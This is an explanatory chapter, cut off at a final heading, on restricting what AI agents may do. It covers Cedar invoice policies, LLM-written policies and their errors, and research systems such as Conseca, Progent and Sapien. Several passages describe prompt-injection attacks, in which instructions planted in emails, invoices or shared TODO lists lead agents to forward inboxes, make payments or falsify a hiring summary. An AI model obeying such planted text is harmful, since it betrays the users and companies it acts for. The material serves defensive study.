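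A narrow template also leaves some decisions open. If a task allows the agent to send sales figures to customers, someone still has to judge which figures are appropriate for which customer. Silverlock therefore treats the two approaches as compatible: the template sets the limits, and a reasoning engine like Google's judges the actions within them.

The dispute then comes down to whether an inference may increase an agent's authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, allow it only to reduce authority. Their system interprets the user's request and produces a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action. The certificate must satisfy this condition:

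*P*(session) ⪯ *P*(static)

*P*(static) is what the agent's credentials allow in general, *P*(session) is what the agent may do for the current request, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". If a user asks for a summary of this period's records, the system hides the export tool even though the agent's credentials permit exports. The certificate depends on the user's message, not on attachments or web pages, so an instruction planted in a document cannot add permission to export.

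Beyond Zero goes further by letting a person's or agent's access grow as well as shrink with current needs. Valente and Zalewski also envisage not asking someone to touch a security key when they work at their usual time and place. The fixed rules would still apply, but an attacker who could imitate an employee's routine would face one fewer check. If inferences could only add restrictions, imitating the routine would give the attacker no access beyond what the fixed rules already allowed.

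Zhu and Wang tested their design on artificial tasks in 306 trials with language models. The complete system carried out no unsafe actions. It still wrongly accepted authority at rates of 9.1 to 27.3 per cent, but only for drafts that it did not execute. Processing the certificates more strictly eliminated these errors but also prevented much of the useful work.

Zhu and Wang say the main remaining difficulty is making the certificate precise. If the user asks for this period's records but the certificate allows all records, the agent can read far more than the user requested while staying within its general permissions.

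## Writing and checking the rules

A certificate that lets an agent read all records, when the user asked for one period's, is a badly written rule. Network administrators have long had the same trouble with firewalls. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), the computer scientist Avishai Wool checked 37 company firewalls for 12 common mistakes, such as a rule that lets in any type of traffic. Wool scored the complexity of each firewall as follows:

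complexity = rules + named objects + *i*(*i* − 1) ÷ 2

Here *i* is the number of networks connected to the firewall, so the last term is the number of pairs of networks that traffic can pass between. Firewalls with higher scores tended to have more mistakes. Wool's follow-up, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), covered 84 firewalls from two vendors and found the same relationship. The first study had also suggested that newer firewall software had fewer mistakes, but the second did not confirm this.

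A rule for an agent tests more facts than a firewall rule does, and those facts come from more places.

### A policy for paying invoices

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A Cedar policy consists of permit and forbid rules. Each rule specifies a principal, an action and a resource, and can add conditions on their attributes or on the context of the request. The policy below is for the agent that pays approved invoices. Amounts are in whole euros.

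```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"createPayment",
  resource is Invoice
)
when {
  context.amount == resource.amount &&
  context.amount <= 2000 &&
  context.vendor == resource.vendor &&
  resource == context.taskInvoice &&
  context has hostPosture &&
  context.hostPosture == "full" &&
  resource.approved &&
  !resource.paid
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"createPayment",
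  resource is Invoice
)
when { resource.vendor.onHold };
```

The symbol && means "and", and ! means "not". The permit rule covers six things:

| Subject | Condition | Where the fact comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Create a payment | The tool call |
| Amount | The invoiced amount, up to €2,000 | The tool call, compared with the accounts system |
| Vendor | The supplier on the invoice | The tool call, compared with the accounts system |
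| Task | The invoice is the one in the task grant | The harness's record of the task |
| Host posture | The server qualifies for full access | The company's attestation service |
| Purpose | The payment settles an existing debt, so the invoice is approved and unpaid | The accounts system |

The forbid rule stops anyone from paying a supplier that the company has put on hold, for example during a fraud investigation.

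The model controls only the values in the tool call. A discount rule in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model cannot change, while the order quantity comes from the model, so the rule can only keep it within limits. If the harness also let the model fill in the task's invoice, the task condition in the invoice policy would offer no protection.

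### Five requests

Suppose invoice 4471 is for €900, a manager has approved it and nobody has paid it. The agent makes five separate requests, each starting from that position:

| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay the supplier €900 from a healthy server | Applies | Does not apply | Allow |
| 2. Pay the supplier €9,000 | Does not apply, because the amount is wrong | Does not apply | Deny |
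| 3. Pay another approved invoice, for renewing the document-signing subscription | Does not apply, because the task is invoice 4471 | Does not apply | Deny |
| 4. Pay €900 when no posture report has arrived | Does not apply, because the attribute is missing | Does not apply | Deny |
| 5. Pay €900 while the supplier is on hold | Applies | Applies | Deny |

No permit or forbid rule applies to requests 2, 3 and 4, so Cedar refuses them, which is called default deny. Request 5 meets every condition of the permit rule, but Cedar refuses it because a forbid rule also applies, and forbid rules override permit rules regardless of their order. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends forbid rules for restrictions that must hold even if someone later writes a broader permit.

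Request 4 depends on the line "context has hostPosture", which checks that the attribute exists before the next line reads it. Without that line, reading the missing value would cause an error. Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, so the payment would still fail for lack of a permit.

The same behaviour is dangerous in the forbid rule. If the supplier database returned a record with no "onHold" field, Cedar would ignore the prohibition and allow request 5. A safer version replaces the last line of the policy:

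```
unless { resource.vendor has onHold && !resource.vendor.onHold };
```

The rule now forbids a payment unless the record positively shows that the supplier is not on hold. The drawback is that a fault in the supplier database stops every payment.

Cedar's validator checks a policy before anyone uses it and can catch some of these omissions. It compares the policy with a schema, which lists the attributes and their types. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bookstore application that gives premium offers to customers with at least two years' membership. Its schema marks years of membership as optional, so a rule that compares the number without first checking that it exists fails validation. The original forbid rule would pass validation if the schema marked "onHold" as required in every supplier record, even if the database sometimes left it out.

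### XACML, Dogwood and Datalog

XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is an older standard, from 2003. Its policies are also rules over attributes, but written in XML, which is much wordier. XACML lets the author choose how to combine conflicting rules. Under "deny-overrides", request 5 fails as it does in Cedar, but under "permit-overrides" it succeeds. A reader therefore has to find the combining method before working out what a set of rules does. XACML handles missing data more carefully. A rule can mark an attribute as required, and if that attribute is missing, the decision point can return "indeterminate" instead of silently dropping the prohibition.

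Neither language keeps a record of earlier events. Cedar gives the same answer to the same request every time, so a limit on the day's total payments works only if another program supplies the total so far. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. Any valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the previous hour.

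Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions are easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 limit that sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero each time and all $6,000 goes through. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then refuses the third transfer.

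AWS's service also keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. Every count starts again in a new session, and no condition can cover more than the past 24 hours. The "paid" field in the accounts system is therefore still needed to stop a second payment of invoice 4471 next week.

Datalog, a language that came out of database research, can follow chains of events. Here is a small policy that keeps confidential data inside the company:

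```
Secret(e) :- ReadsConfidential(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)   :- SendsOutside(a), Secret(a).
```

The symbol :- means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line labels an event as secret if it reads confidential data. The second line also labels an event as secret if it depends on a secret event, and because this rule refers to itself, it covers chains of any length. If the agent reads bank details, writes a summary and passes the summary to another agent, the third line stops that agent from emailing it to an outsider.

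*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that applies such rules to running agents. One of its rules blocks an outgoing message only if it depends on both sensitive data and untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks with planted prompt injections, a policy that tracks these dependencies cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. FORGE treats a model's output as dependent on every message in its history, which is safe but blocks some harmless messages. This would badly hamper an invoice agent, because every invoice is text from an outsider.

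| | Cedar | XACML | Dogwood | Datalog in FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permission and a prohibition both apply | Prohibition wins | The author chooses | Prohibition wins | Prohibition wins |
| A rule needs a missing fact | Cedar ignores the rule | The result can be "indeterminate" | As in Cedar | The fact counts as false |
| Earlier events | Only if another program supplies them | Only if another program supplies them | Events in one session | Chains of any length |
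| Automated analysis | Covers every request the schema allows | Research tools exist | Unavailable for conditions on history | Sometimes incomplete for rules that refer to themselves |

### From plain language to Cedar at Amazon

Many of the people who know a company's payment rules can't write Cedar. Amazon's answer is AgentCore Policy, which became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It turns a plain-English rule into Cedar as follows:

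1. An administrator writes a rule, for example that the refund agent may process refunds of less than $500.
2. Software builds a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's MCP tools.
3. A language model translates the rule into Cedar.
4. The validator checks the result against the schema and rejects any tool or parameter that does not exist.
5. An analysis program looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. Its findings guide corrections.
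6. When the administrator attaches the policy to a gateway, the program analyses all the rules together. If it finds a conflict, the operation fails with an explanation.

The gateway then checks each tool call against the finished Cedar rules without using a language model. It can also hide from the agent any tool whose calls the rules would always deny. These checks cover only calls that pass through the gateway, so the company still has to translate the policy into controls for the operating system and network.

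The main weakness is that the English wording can be ambiguous. AWS warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable" and against mixing "and" with "or". Suppose a rule allows a payment "when a manager has approved it or the amount is under €100 and the supplier is known", and a manager approves €900 for an unknown supplier. The payment is permitted if the supplier condition applies only to small payments, but not if it applies to all payments. Both readings translate into valid Cedar, so steps 4 and 5 would accept either translation.

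### What policy analysis can prove

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, which makes it possible to translate a policy into a logical formula. A program called a solver can then answer questions about every request the schema allows, whereas tests cover only the requests that somebody thought to try. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of requests that policy *P* allows. The solver can prove or disprove statements such as these:

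- *A*(*P*) = ∅, which means that the policy allows nothing
- *A*(*P*₁) = *A*(*P*₂), which means that two policies always give the same verdict
- *A*(*P*₁) ⊆ *A*(*P*₂), which means that *P*₁ allows nothing that *P*₂ refuses

If the third statement is false, the solver produces a request that *P*₁ allows and *P*₂ does not, which is useful for reviewing changes. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives a bulk discount on orders of 50 items or more, except on limited-edition products. An administrator changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the analysis reports the new policy as more permissive, even though the extra condition looks like a tightening.

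People find such changes hard to spot by reading. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) gave reviewers a tool that works out and summarises what a policy allows. The reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of a policy-change review rose from 39 to 93 per cent.

A solver can compare a policy only with another formal statement, so somebody has to write down what the policy is supposed to do. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use a lower and an upper limit for this:

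*L* ⊆ *A*(*P*) ⊆ *U*

*L* contains the requests that the policy must allow, and *U* contains every request it may allow. For the invoice agent, *L* might hold payments of approved, unpaid invoices under the right conditions, and *U* might exclude anything above €2,000. A language model proposes a policy, and the solver checks it against both limits, which the model cannot change. Each failure shows whether the model should tighten or loosen the policy.

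The limits can be wrong too. If nobody thought to exclude suppliers on hold from *U*, a policy without the forbid rule would pass. AutoCedar gives the example of a musician who lets band members download an unreleased album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. No later check can detect this mistake, so the reviewer has to notice it in the schema.

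### How often model-written policies are wrong

Models often get the meaning of a policy wrong when they write it without such checks. In the AutoCedar tests, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna turned 200 written requirements into Cedar, and the solver compared each result with a correct policy. The model matched the correct policy in 132 cases (66 per cent) when it wrote the policy directly and in 178 (89 per cent) with AutoCedar. Of the other 22 AutoCedar runs, three did not finish and 19 produced policies that satisfied their limits, but the limits were wrong. In 17 of those 19 cases, the limits required access that the correct policy refused. AutoCedar can use a language model in place of a human reviewer, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated it with people reviewing the limits.

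A good explanation of a policy is weak evidence that the policy is right. In 2025, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers asked models to explain 587 AWS policies in English and then rebuild each policy from the explanation. Depending on the model, between 15.4 and 93.7 per cent of the rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals. The models with the best explanations were not always the best at rebuilding. The models are now old, but the test is informative because each model worked from its own description, so the errors can't be due to ambiguous human writing.

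People also make many mistakes when they write policies. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 open-source projects that use one of three policy languages. Depending on the language, between 40.6 and 55.7 per cent of the developers' own policies failed the official validator. Reparo wrote new policies from each project's code, comments and documentation, and at least 99 per cent of them passed after automatic repairs. Passing shows only that a policy is well formed. When a second group of models wrote test requests from the same material, the Cedar policies gave the expected answer in 82.0 to 86.5 per cent of cases. Human reviewers found that 3.1 to 8.5 per cent of the sampled tests were wrong, so faulty tests caused some of the mismatches.

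The best figures come from a narrower job. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, had a model read one sentence at a time and fill in a fixed form: who may or may not do what, to which resource, under which condition. Ordinary software then built the policy. The rules were faithful to 95.7 per cent of 714 sentences. That sounds high, but small error rates add up over a whole policy. If errors are independent, the chance that all the rules from a 30-sentence policy are right is:

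0.957³⁰ ≈ 0.27

Habib and colleagues reduce the risk by translating each rule back into English and asking a model whether the original sentence supports it. This check sent 10.5 per cent of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. If the person corrected all 26, five errors would remain in the 714 sentences, and the chance that a 30-sentence policy contains no errors would rise to about 81 per cent. Checks on the form of the rules are much weaker. In tests of the researchers' earlier system, such checks caught only 9.2 per cent of planted errors that made a rule too broad, such as allowing access to a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed only the patient's identifier.

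### Google's judge at run time

Google Cloud's semantic governance policies avoid translation errors by keeping the rules in ordinary English. An administrator writes a constraint, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75, and a language model judges every proposed tool call against it. Google's gateway intercepts the reply from the agent's model and sends the proposed call to the judging model, along with the constraints, the user's prompt, the list of tools and the conversation so far. The judging model also checks the call against what the user asked for, unless the administrator has turned this check off. If either check fails, the gateway removes the call from the reply and gives the agent a reason.

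In the second check, the judging model can refuse actions unrelated to the user's request, a rule that is hard to write in Cedar. For example, if a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the model can refuse. A Cedar policy could do this only if somebody had set up a task for calendar summaries and left email out of it. Administrators can also change a constraint without changing the agent's code.

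A company that writes its rules in English gives up the ability to analyse them. No solver can list the requests that an English sentence allows, and the model that judges requests may give inconsistent verdicts. A mistake in a Cedar rule, by contrast, has the same effect every time, so a reviewer who finds it can fix it once. Each judgement also uses tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires the agent to call its model without streaming, so no part of a reply can appear before the whole reply is ready.

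Google's overview of the feature gives no error rates. In a related test from a 2025 study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, models read a formal AWS policy and predicted whether it would allow each of 20 requests. They were right 59.1 to 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models judging plain English may do far better, but a company would need to measure this on its own rules. The conversation that the judging model reads can also contain an attacker's text, and Silverlock sees this weakness in all inferred intent.

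Google presents the judge as a layer on top of fixed permissions. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* describes these permissions, which can allow or deny particular agents the use of particular tools. As in Cedar, a denial overrides an allowance. A limit such as $75 belongs in a fixed rule wherever the system can read the amount, because comparing two numbers does not require judgement.

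### Stale facts, divided ownership and pressure to widen access

Information about suppliers and approvals can become stale, as can information about host posture. If the decision point refreshes its copy of the supplier list every hour, payments to a supplier may continue for up to an hour after the fraud team puts it on hold. Someone has to be responsible for keeping each attribute current. The six conditions and one prohibition in the invoice policy already depend on the accounts system, the supplier database, the harness and the attestation service.

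Those systems often have different owners, who may disagree. Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, interviewed security and network staff at three universities and studied 100 real help-desk requests. One typical conflict starts when a department bans outsiders from its code server and later takes on an outside collaborator. In their design, a language model works out which access the user wants, but the rule changes only if the owners agree:

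permit = (the requester's group allows it) AND (the resource's group allows it)

A translation mistake takes effect only if the owners also miss it. The best models translated up to 96.9 per cent of requests correctly for small networks, but some fell below 20 per cent as the network grew. Giving the model only the relevant part of the network raised the best result to 98.7 per cent.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) warn in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that rules as narrow as theirs can lead developers to turn protection off entirely. They used a model to turn an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, then replayed recorded runs against it and counted how many it would block. In one set of ordinary tasks with no attacker, the Cedar rules blocked all 89 runs that tried to change a record. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate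 the patient's details and get confirmation first, as the written policy did. Mondl and colleagues interpret the high figures as thorough coverage, but they did not measure how much useful work the agents could still do, and a policy that banned all changes would have scored even higher.

More often, someone grants too much access. Silverlock notes that policy owners may do this to avoid support tickets, and Surapani and colleagues find that developers are tempted to give an agent every tool and credential at the start because agents are useful for their flexibility. Mostofa and colleagues cite a 2023 accident in which Microsoft researchers meant to share one dataset but attached a token that gave access to a whole storage account, exposing 38 terabytes. Surapani and colleagues recommend judging a least-privilege system by its wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks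 it stops. A company that counts only attacks will miss the complaints that build up until someone widens the rule.

### Task templates

The Cedar policy for invoices can serve as one of Silverlock's task templates, because it covers a kind of task and contains no invoice number. When a clerk starts a task, the harness records the invoice, and the same rule then applies only to that invoice. A person can review a template before any run begins, whereas some research systems generate a new policy for each prompt.

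A template is still a guess about what the task needs, and logs of actual runs can improve it. Silverlock calls this process the Grant Review Loop. Software compares each template with what agents did and proposes two kinds of change:

- If many successful runs never used a permission, it proposes removing it.
- If a refusal keeps occurring in runs that failed, and the task's definition and the resource's owner both support the access, it proposes adding it.

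A person decides, and the change applies only to later tasks.

An agent may still need a permission it hasn't used recently. Suppose the agent needs to cancel a payment only when a bank rejects the transfer, which happens in one run out of 200. The chance of seeing no cancellations in 100 runs is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. A reviewer who checked 100 runs would therefore probably not see the permission used, and if they removed it, the next rejected transfer would leave the task stuck.

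Repeated refusals are even less reliable as evidence. Suppose the logs contain 40 refused attempts to email suppliers. The agents may have needed to ask for missing bank details, or one fraudster may have planted the same instruction in 40 invoices. If the software widened the template automatically, the fraudster could obtain the permission by repeating the instruction often enough. The reviewer should check whether the attempts trace back to one sender and whether the runs failed without the email. Counting runs instead of attempts also helps, because an agent may retry the same call many times in one run.

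*AgentGuardian* (2026) builds the policy from logs. Users work with the agent normally during a trial period, and software turns the recorded tool calls into rules for each tool. This saves writing the first draft, but the rules depend on what happens during the trial. An attack during that period would look like normal behaviour, and if no transfer was rejected during a month-long trial, the policy would not let the agent cancel one.

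Amazon and Google let administrators run a new policy without enforcing it. The system records what it would have refused, and Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a report of everything that "would have been blocked". This trial can reveal, before anyone complains, that a rule would stop ordinary work. It cannot show how the agent would react to a refusal, because the trial allows every call. Once the policy is enforced, an agent that cannot email a supplier might give up, ask the clerk or look for another permitted tool that sends messages.

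## Deriving permitted actions from a stated goal

A company can write a task template for paying invoices because it pays them every week, but a general-purpose assistant also receives requests that nobody planned for. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two such requests, one to refund the person who sent the user money last week and one to summarise the user's inbox. The agent handling each request has a tool called send_money. The first agent needs it, but if the second uses it, something has gone wrong, because summarising email never requires a payment.

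A fixed rule that allows send_money lets an agent send a refund its user requested, but also lets it follow an instruction, planted in an email, to make a payment another user never requested. A fixed rule that forbids send_money blocks the refund too. The two payments could involve the same tool, recipient and amount, and differ only in what the user asked for. Several research systems therefore use a language model to write a new policy for each request and ordinary software to enforce it.

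### Conseca's policy for each request

The simplest policy of this kind is a list of permitted tools. For the inbox summary, the list might contain only the tool for reading email. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system that can also restrict a tool's arguments.

Conseca gives the policy-writing model the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as the user's name and file names. It leaves out the contents of emails, because an attacker could have written them. For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it, sets a pattern that the arguments must match and gives a reason in English. In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allows the agent to send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids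 deleting email, since the task doesn't involve that.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks they wrote themselves. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably requested it.

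According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud now uses the design in its platform for company agents.

Keeping untrusted text away from the policy writer also withholds information the task may depend on. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in their manager's email, Conseca has to select which tools to allow without reading the email. In the refund example, the agent gets the sender and amount only when it reads the transaction history, so a policy written before then can allow send_money but cannot specify the right recipient or amount.

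### Progent's changes to a policy

One solution is to revise the policy as the agent learns more. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system whose rules allow or forbid particular tools with particular arguments and refuse everything else. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice. The policy changes as follows:

1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
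2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes to add the tools for reading email, looking up the account and posting to it.
3. The agent finds that the account is called "alice". The model proposes to restrict posting to that account.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model is fooled, it proposes to add the tool for sending email.

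The changes in steps 2 and 4 both add tools because of something in an email, and software cannot reliably tell which of them the user would want. It can reliably tell that both add authority. With *A*(*P*) again meaning everything that policy *P* allows, a solver checks whether the proposed replacement *P*′ meets this condition:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent automatically adopts a change that adds no authority, as in step 3. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a rule that the user set in advance. Fooling the model is therefore not enough for an attacker to silently gain a new permission.

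On AgentDojo, a set of tasks with planted prompt injections, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. The first policy alone reduced it to 2.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every proposed expansion, so the protection came from the first policy and the model's choice of what to add, not from the approval step.

Only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval, so interruptions would be rare. Approval may still be a weak safeguard, because people tend to grant it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its programming agent approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests.

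Progent also cannot stop an attack that needs no extra permission. For example, a web page might lead a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several that would suit the user.

### Sapien's policy language

Google researchers published Sapien in October 2026. A Sapien policy can refer to information that the agent has not read yet. For instance, it can require a payment to match an amount on the invoice list, even though the amount is unknown when the model writes the policy. Unlike Progent, Sapien applies its original rules to new facts instead of rewriting them.

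The policy-writing model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It drafts a policy with an explanation, and then a second call to the model checks the draft against a list of common mistakes, such as leaving out a tool the agent needs for reading. Both steps happen before the agent opens an email or web page, so text planted there cannot affect the first policy.

The policies are based on regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to describe patterns in text. In Sapien, they describe patterns of tool calls:

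| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a . b | Call a, then b |
| a + b | Call either a or b |
| a* | Call a any number of times |
| a ∥ b | Do both, with their steps in any mixture |
| a@x | Call a, and store its arguments and result under the name x |
| defer(g) | Fill in this part of the policy later |

### The Acme invoice, call by call

Suppose a user writes "Pay my Acme invoice". With invented tool names, the policy could look like this:

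```
list_invoices@inv .
pay_invoice(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_list))

def on_list(amount):
    return any(i["vendor"] == "Acme" and i["amount"] == amount
               for i in inv.result)
```

The agent must first read the list of invoices, which Sapien stores as "inv". The agent may then make one payment, which must go to Acme. The function "on_list" checks that the amount appears on an Acme invoice in the stored list.

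Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Here, the automaton starts in state 0, moves to state 1 when the agent has read the list and reaches state 2 after the payment. Suppose the list contains an invoice for €900 from Acme and one for €400 from another company, Birch. A confused or hijacked agent might make these calls:

| Call | State | Verdict | Reason |
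|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Acme €900 | 0 | Deny | The agent has not read the list |
| Read the list | 0 | Allow | The automaton moves to state 1 |
| Pay Birch €400 | 1 | Deny | The vendor must be Acme |
| Pay Acme €9,000 | 1 | Deny | No Acme invoice has this amount |
| Pay Acme €900 | 1 | Allow | The automaton moves to state 2 |
| Pay Acme €900 again | 2 | Deny | The policy allows no further calls |

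After each refusal, Sapien shows the agent which argument failed and the condition's code, so the agent can correct an honest mistake.

The last refusal applies only within this task. If the user makes the same request tomorrow, a new automaton starts in state 0, so the payment service still needs its own check for repeat payments. The automaton would also accept a false Acme invoice if it were on the list.

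The automaton is more complicated when a call could belong to more than one part of a task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to forward Acme's invoice to the accounts department and answer a question from Bob, in either order. Both parts begin with an inbox search, and the policy doesn't restrict the search terms. When the agent searches for "Bob", Sapien can't determine which part the search is for, so it keeps two possible histories. After a second search, for "Acme", both histories have results for each part, but in one the results are swapped. The agent then asks to forward a message, which must be an Acme invoice from the invoice search results. This is true in only one history, so Sapien discards the other. It refuses a call only if none of the remaining histories allows it.

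### Deferred parts and model-judged checks

Some requests don't specify what the agent will need to do. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", a policy without deferred rules would have to allow every tool once the agent had read the page. Sapien's policy allows the agent to fetch the page and defers the remaining rules until it arrives. Sapien then sends the page's text to the policy-writing model as a new instruction and adds the resulting rules to the policy. If the tasks are to forward Acme's invoice to the accounts department and email Alice a summary of notes.md, the new rules allow one forwarded message and one email, each to a fixed recipient.

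This gives outside text a way to influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a user who asks an agent to do the tasks on a page has delegated the decision to that page, as if its text were part of the request. That is reasonable for a list that only the user can edit. On a shared list, anyone who can edit it could add a task to pay themselves, and Sapien would write a rule permitting the payment.

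Conditions in code also cannot determine whether the email to Alice is a faithful summary of notes.md. For such cases, the policy can have a language model answer one yes-or-no question, given only the email and the file. An instruction planted in the file could cause the model to answer incorrectly. The email could then contain something other than a summary, but the fixed conditions would still allow only one email, and only to Alice.

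### A test that assumes the agent is hijacked

In Progent's tests, an attack could fail because the policy blocked it or because the agent's model did not follow the planted instruction. To measure the policy alone, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

They also assumed that every model-judged check gives the attacker the answer they want, and that a deferred part permits everything if the attacker could have influenced the text used to fill it in. They trusted the model only to write the first policy and to fill in deferred parts from text that no attacker had touched. The method also depends on the request coming from the user, the tools working as documented, and the agent being unable to bypass Sapien.

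They decided each case as follows:

1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
2. If the benchmark supplies a working sequence of calls for the attack and the policy allows it, the attack succeeds.
3. If another model, given the policy and the attacker's goal, finds a permitted sequence that works, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers judged the remaining cases themselves.

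This is a much harder test than waiting to see whether an agent follows an injected instruction, so its results are not comparable with Progent's. However, the researchers counted some attacks as blocked based only on their own judgement.

The tests used two benchmarks, AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer ones and more than 600 tools in 32 applications. Toolathlon has no attackers, so the researchers wrote the attack goals. They compared Sapien with an agent with no policy and with one that had a list of tools for each task, in the style of Conseca but without limits on arguments. The AgentDojo ranges below cover four models from Google and Anthropic, and the Toolathlon figures are for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

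| Measure | No policy | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: share of 949 attacks blocked | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon: share of 212 attacks blocked | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| AgentDojo: fewer tasks completed than with no policy | – | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| AgentDojo: average time per task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Toolathlon: average time per task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

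Tool lists do well on AgentDojo because most of its attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. On Toolathlon, the attacks misuse tools that the task requires. For example, one attacker wants the agent to change a rejected job candidate to a "strong hire" in an interview summary it is supposed to write. Invoice fraud is more like the Toolathlon attacks, since the agent has to be able to make payments.

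On both benchmarks, more than 80 per cent of the attacks that Sapien failed to block depended on the meaning of a text, as the false job recommendation does. One AgentDojo attack, which accounted for 36 per cent of the successful attacks on that benchmark, only asks the agent to include a certain sentence in its answer. Sapien could not have stopped it because the answer is not a tool call.

On the full set of Toolathlon tasks, Sapien's completion rate was within 4 per cent of the rate with no policy. In a smaller comparison with all four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. Tool lists did worse than Sapien with three of the four models and equally well with the fourth. A tool list can only allow a tool with any arguments or withhold it, and the policy writer often withholds risky tools. In one AgentDojo task, the policy writer left out the tool for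 sending email, but the user's TODO list turned out to include sending a reply. Sapien deferred the decision about email and later allowed a reply to the sender only.

Writing the policy accounts for most of the extra time. It took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task, compared with 28 seconds for a tool list. Once the policy exists, checking a call against its fixed conditions takes less than a millisecond. The delay is easier to accept in a job that takes ten minutes than in one that would otherwise take 12 seconds.

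### Vague requests and wrong guesses

A policy derived from a request cannot be more precise than the request. "Handle my inbox" could justify almost any use of email, so Sapien writes a broad policy. If the user asks the agent to reply to Bob and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, the policy allows a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. Sapien does not ask the user which Bob they meant, though Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding this.

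The model also has to predict what the data will look like. In one test, it required the user's wording, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another, a user asked to update a standing order for rent that the bank had recorded as a one-time payment, and the judging model rejected the change. On Toolathlon, agents overcame 84 per cent of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a permitted one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Those refusals mostly blocked the one call that the task depended on, such as the payment, so the agent had no other way to complete the task.

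Other mistakes made policies too loose. One policy specified which payment the agent could edit but didn't restrict the new recipient, so an attacker could have redirected the money. Another misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted. A check against the tool's schema, like the one Cedar's validator performs, would have caught the misspelling but not the missing restriction on the recipient.

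### Choosing permissions with a small classifier

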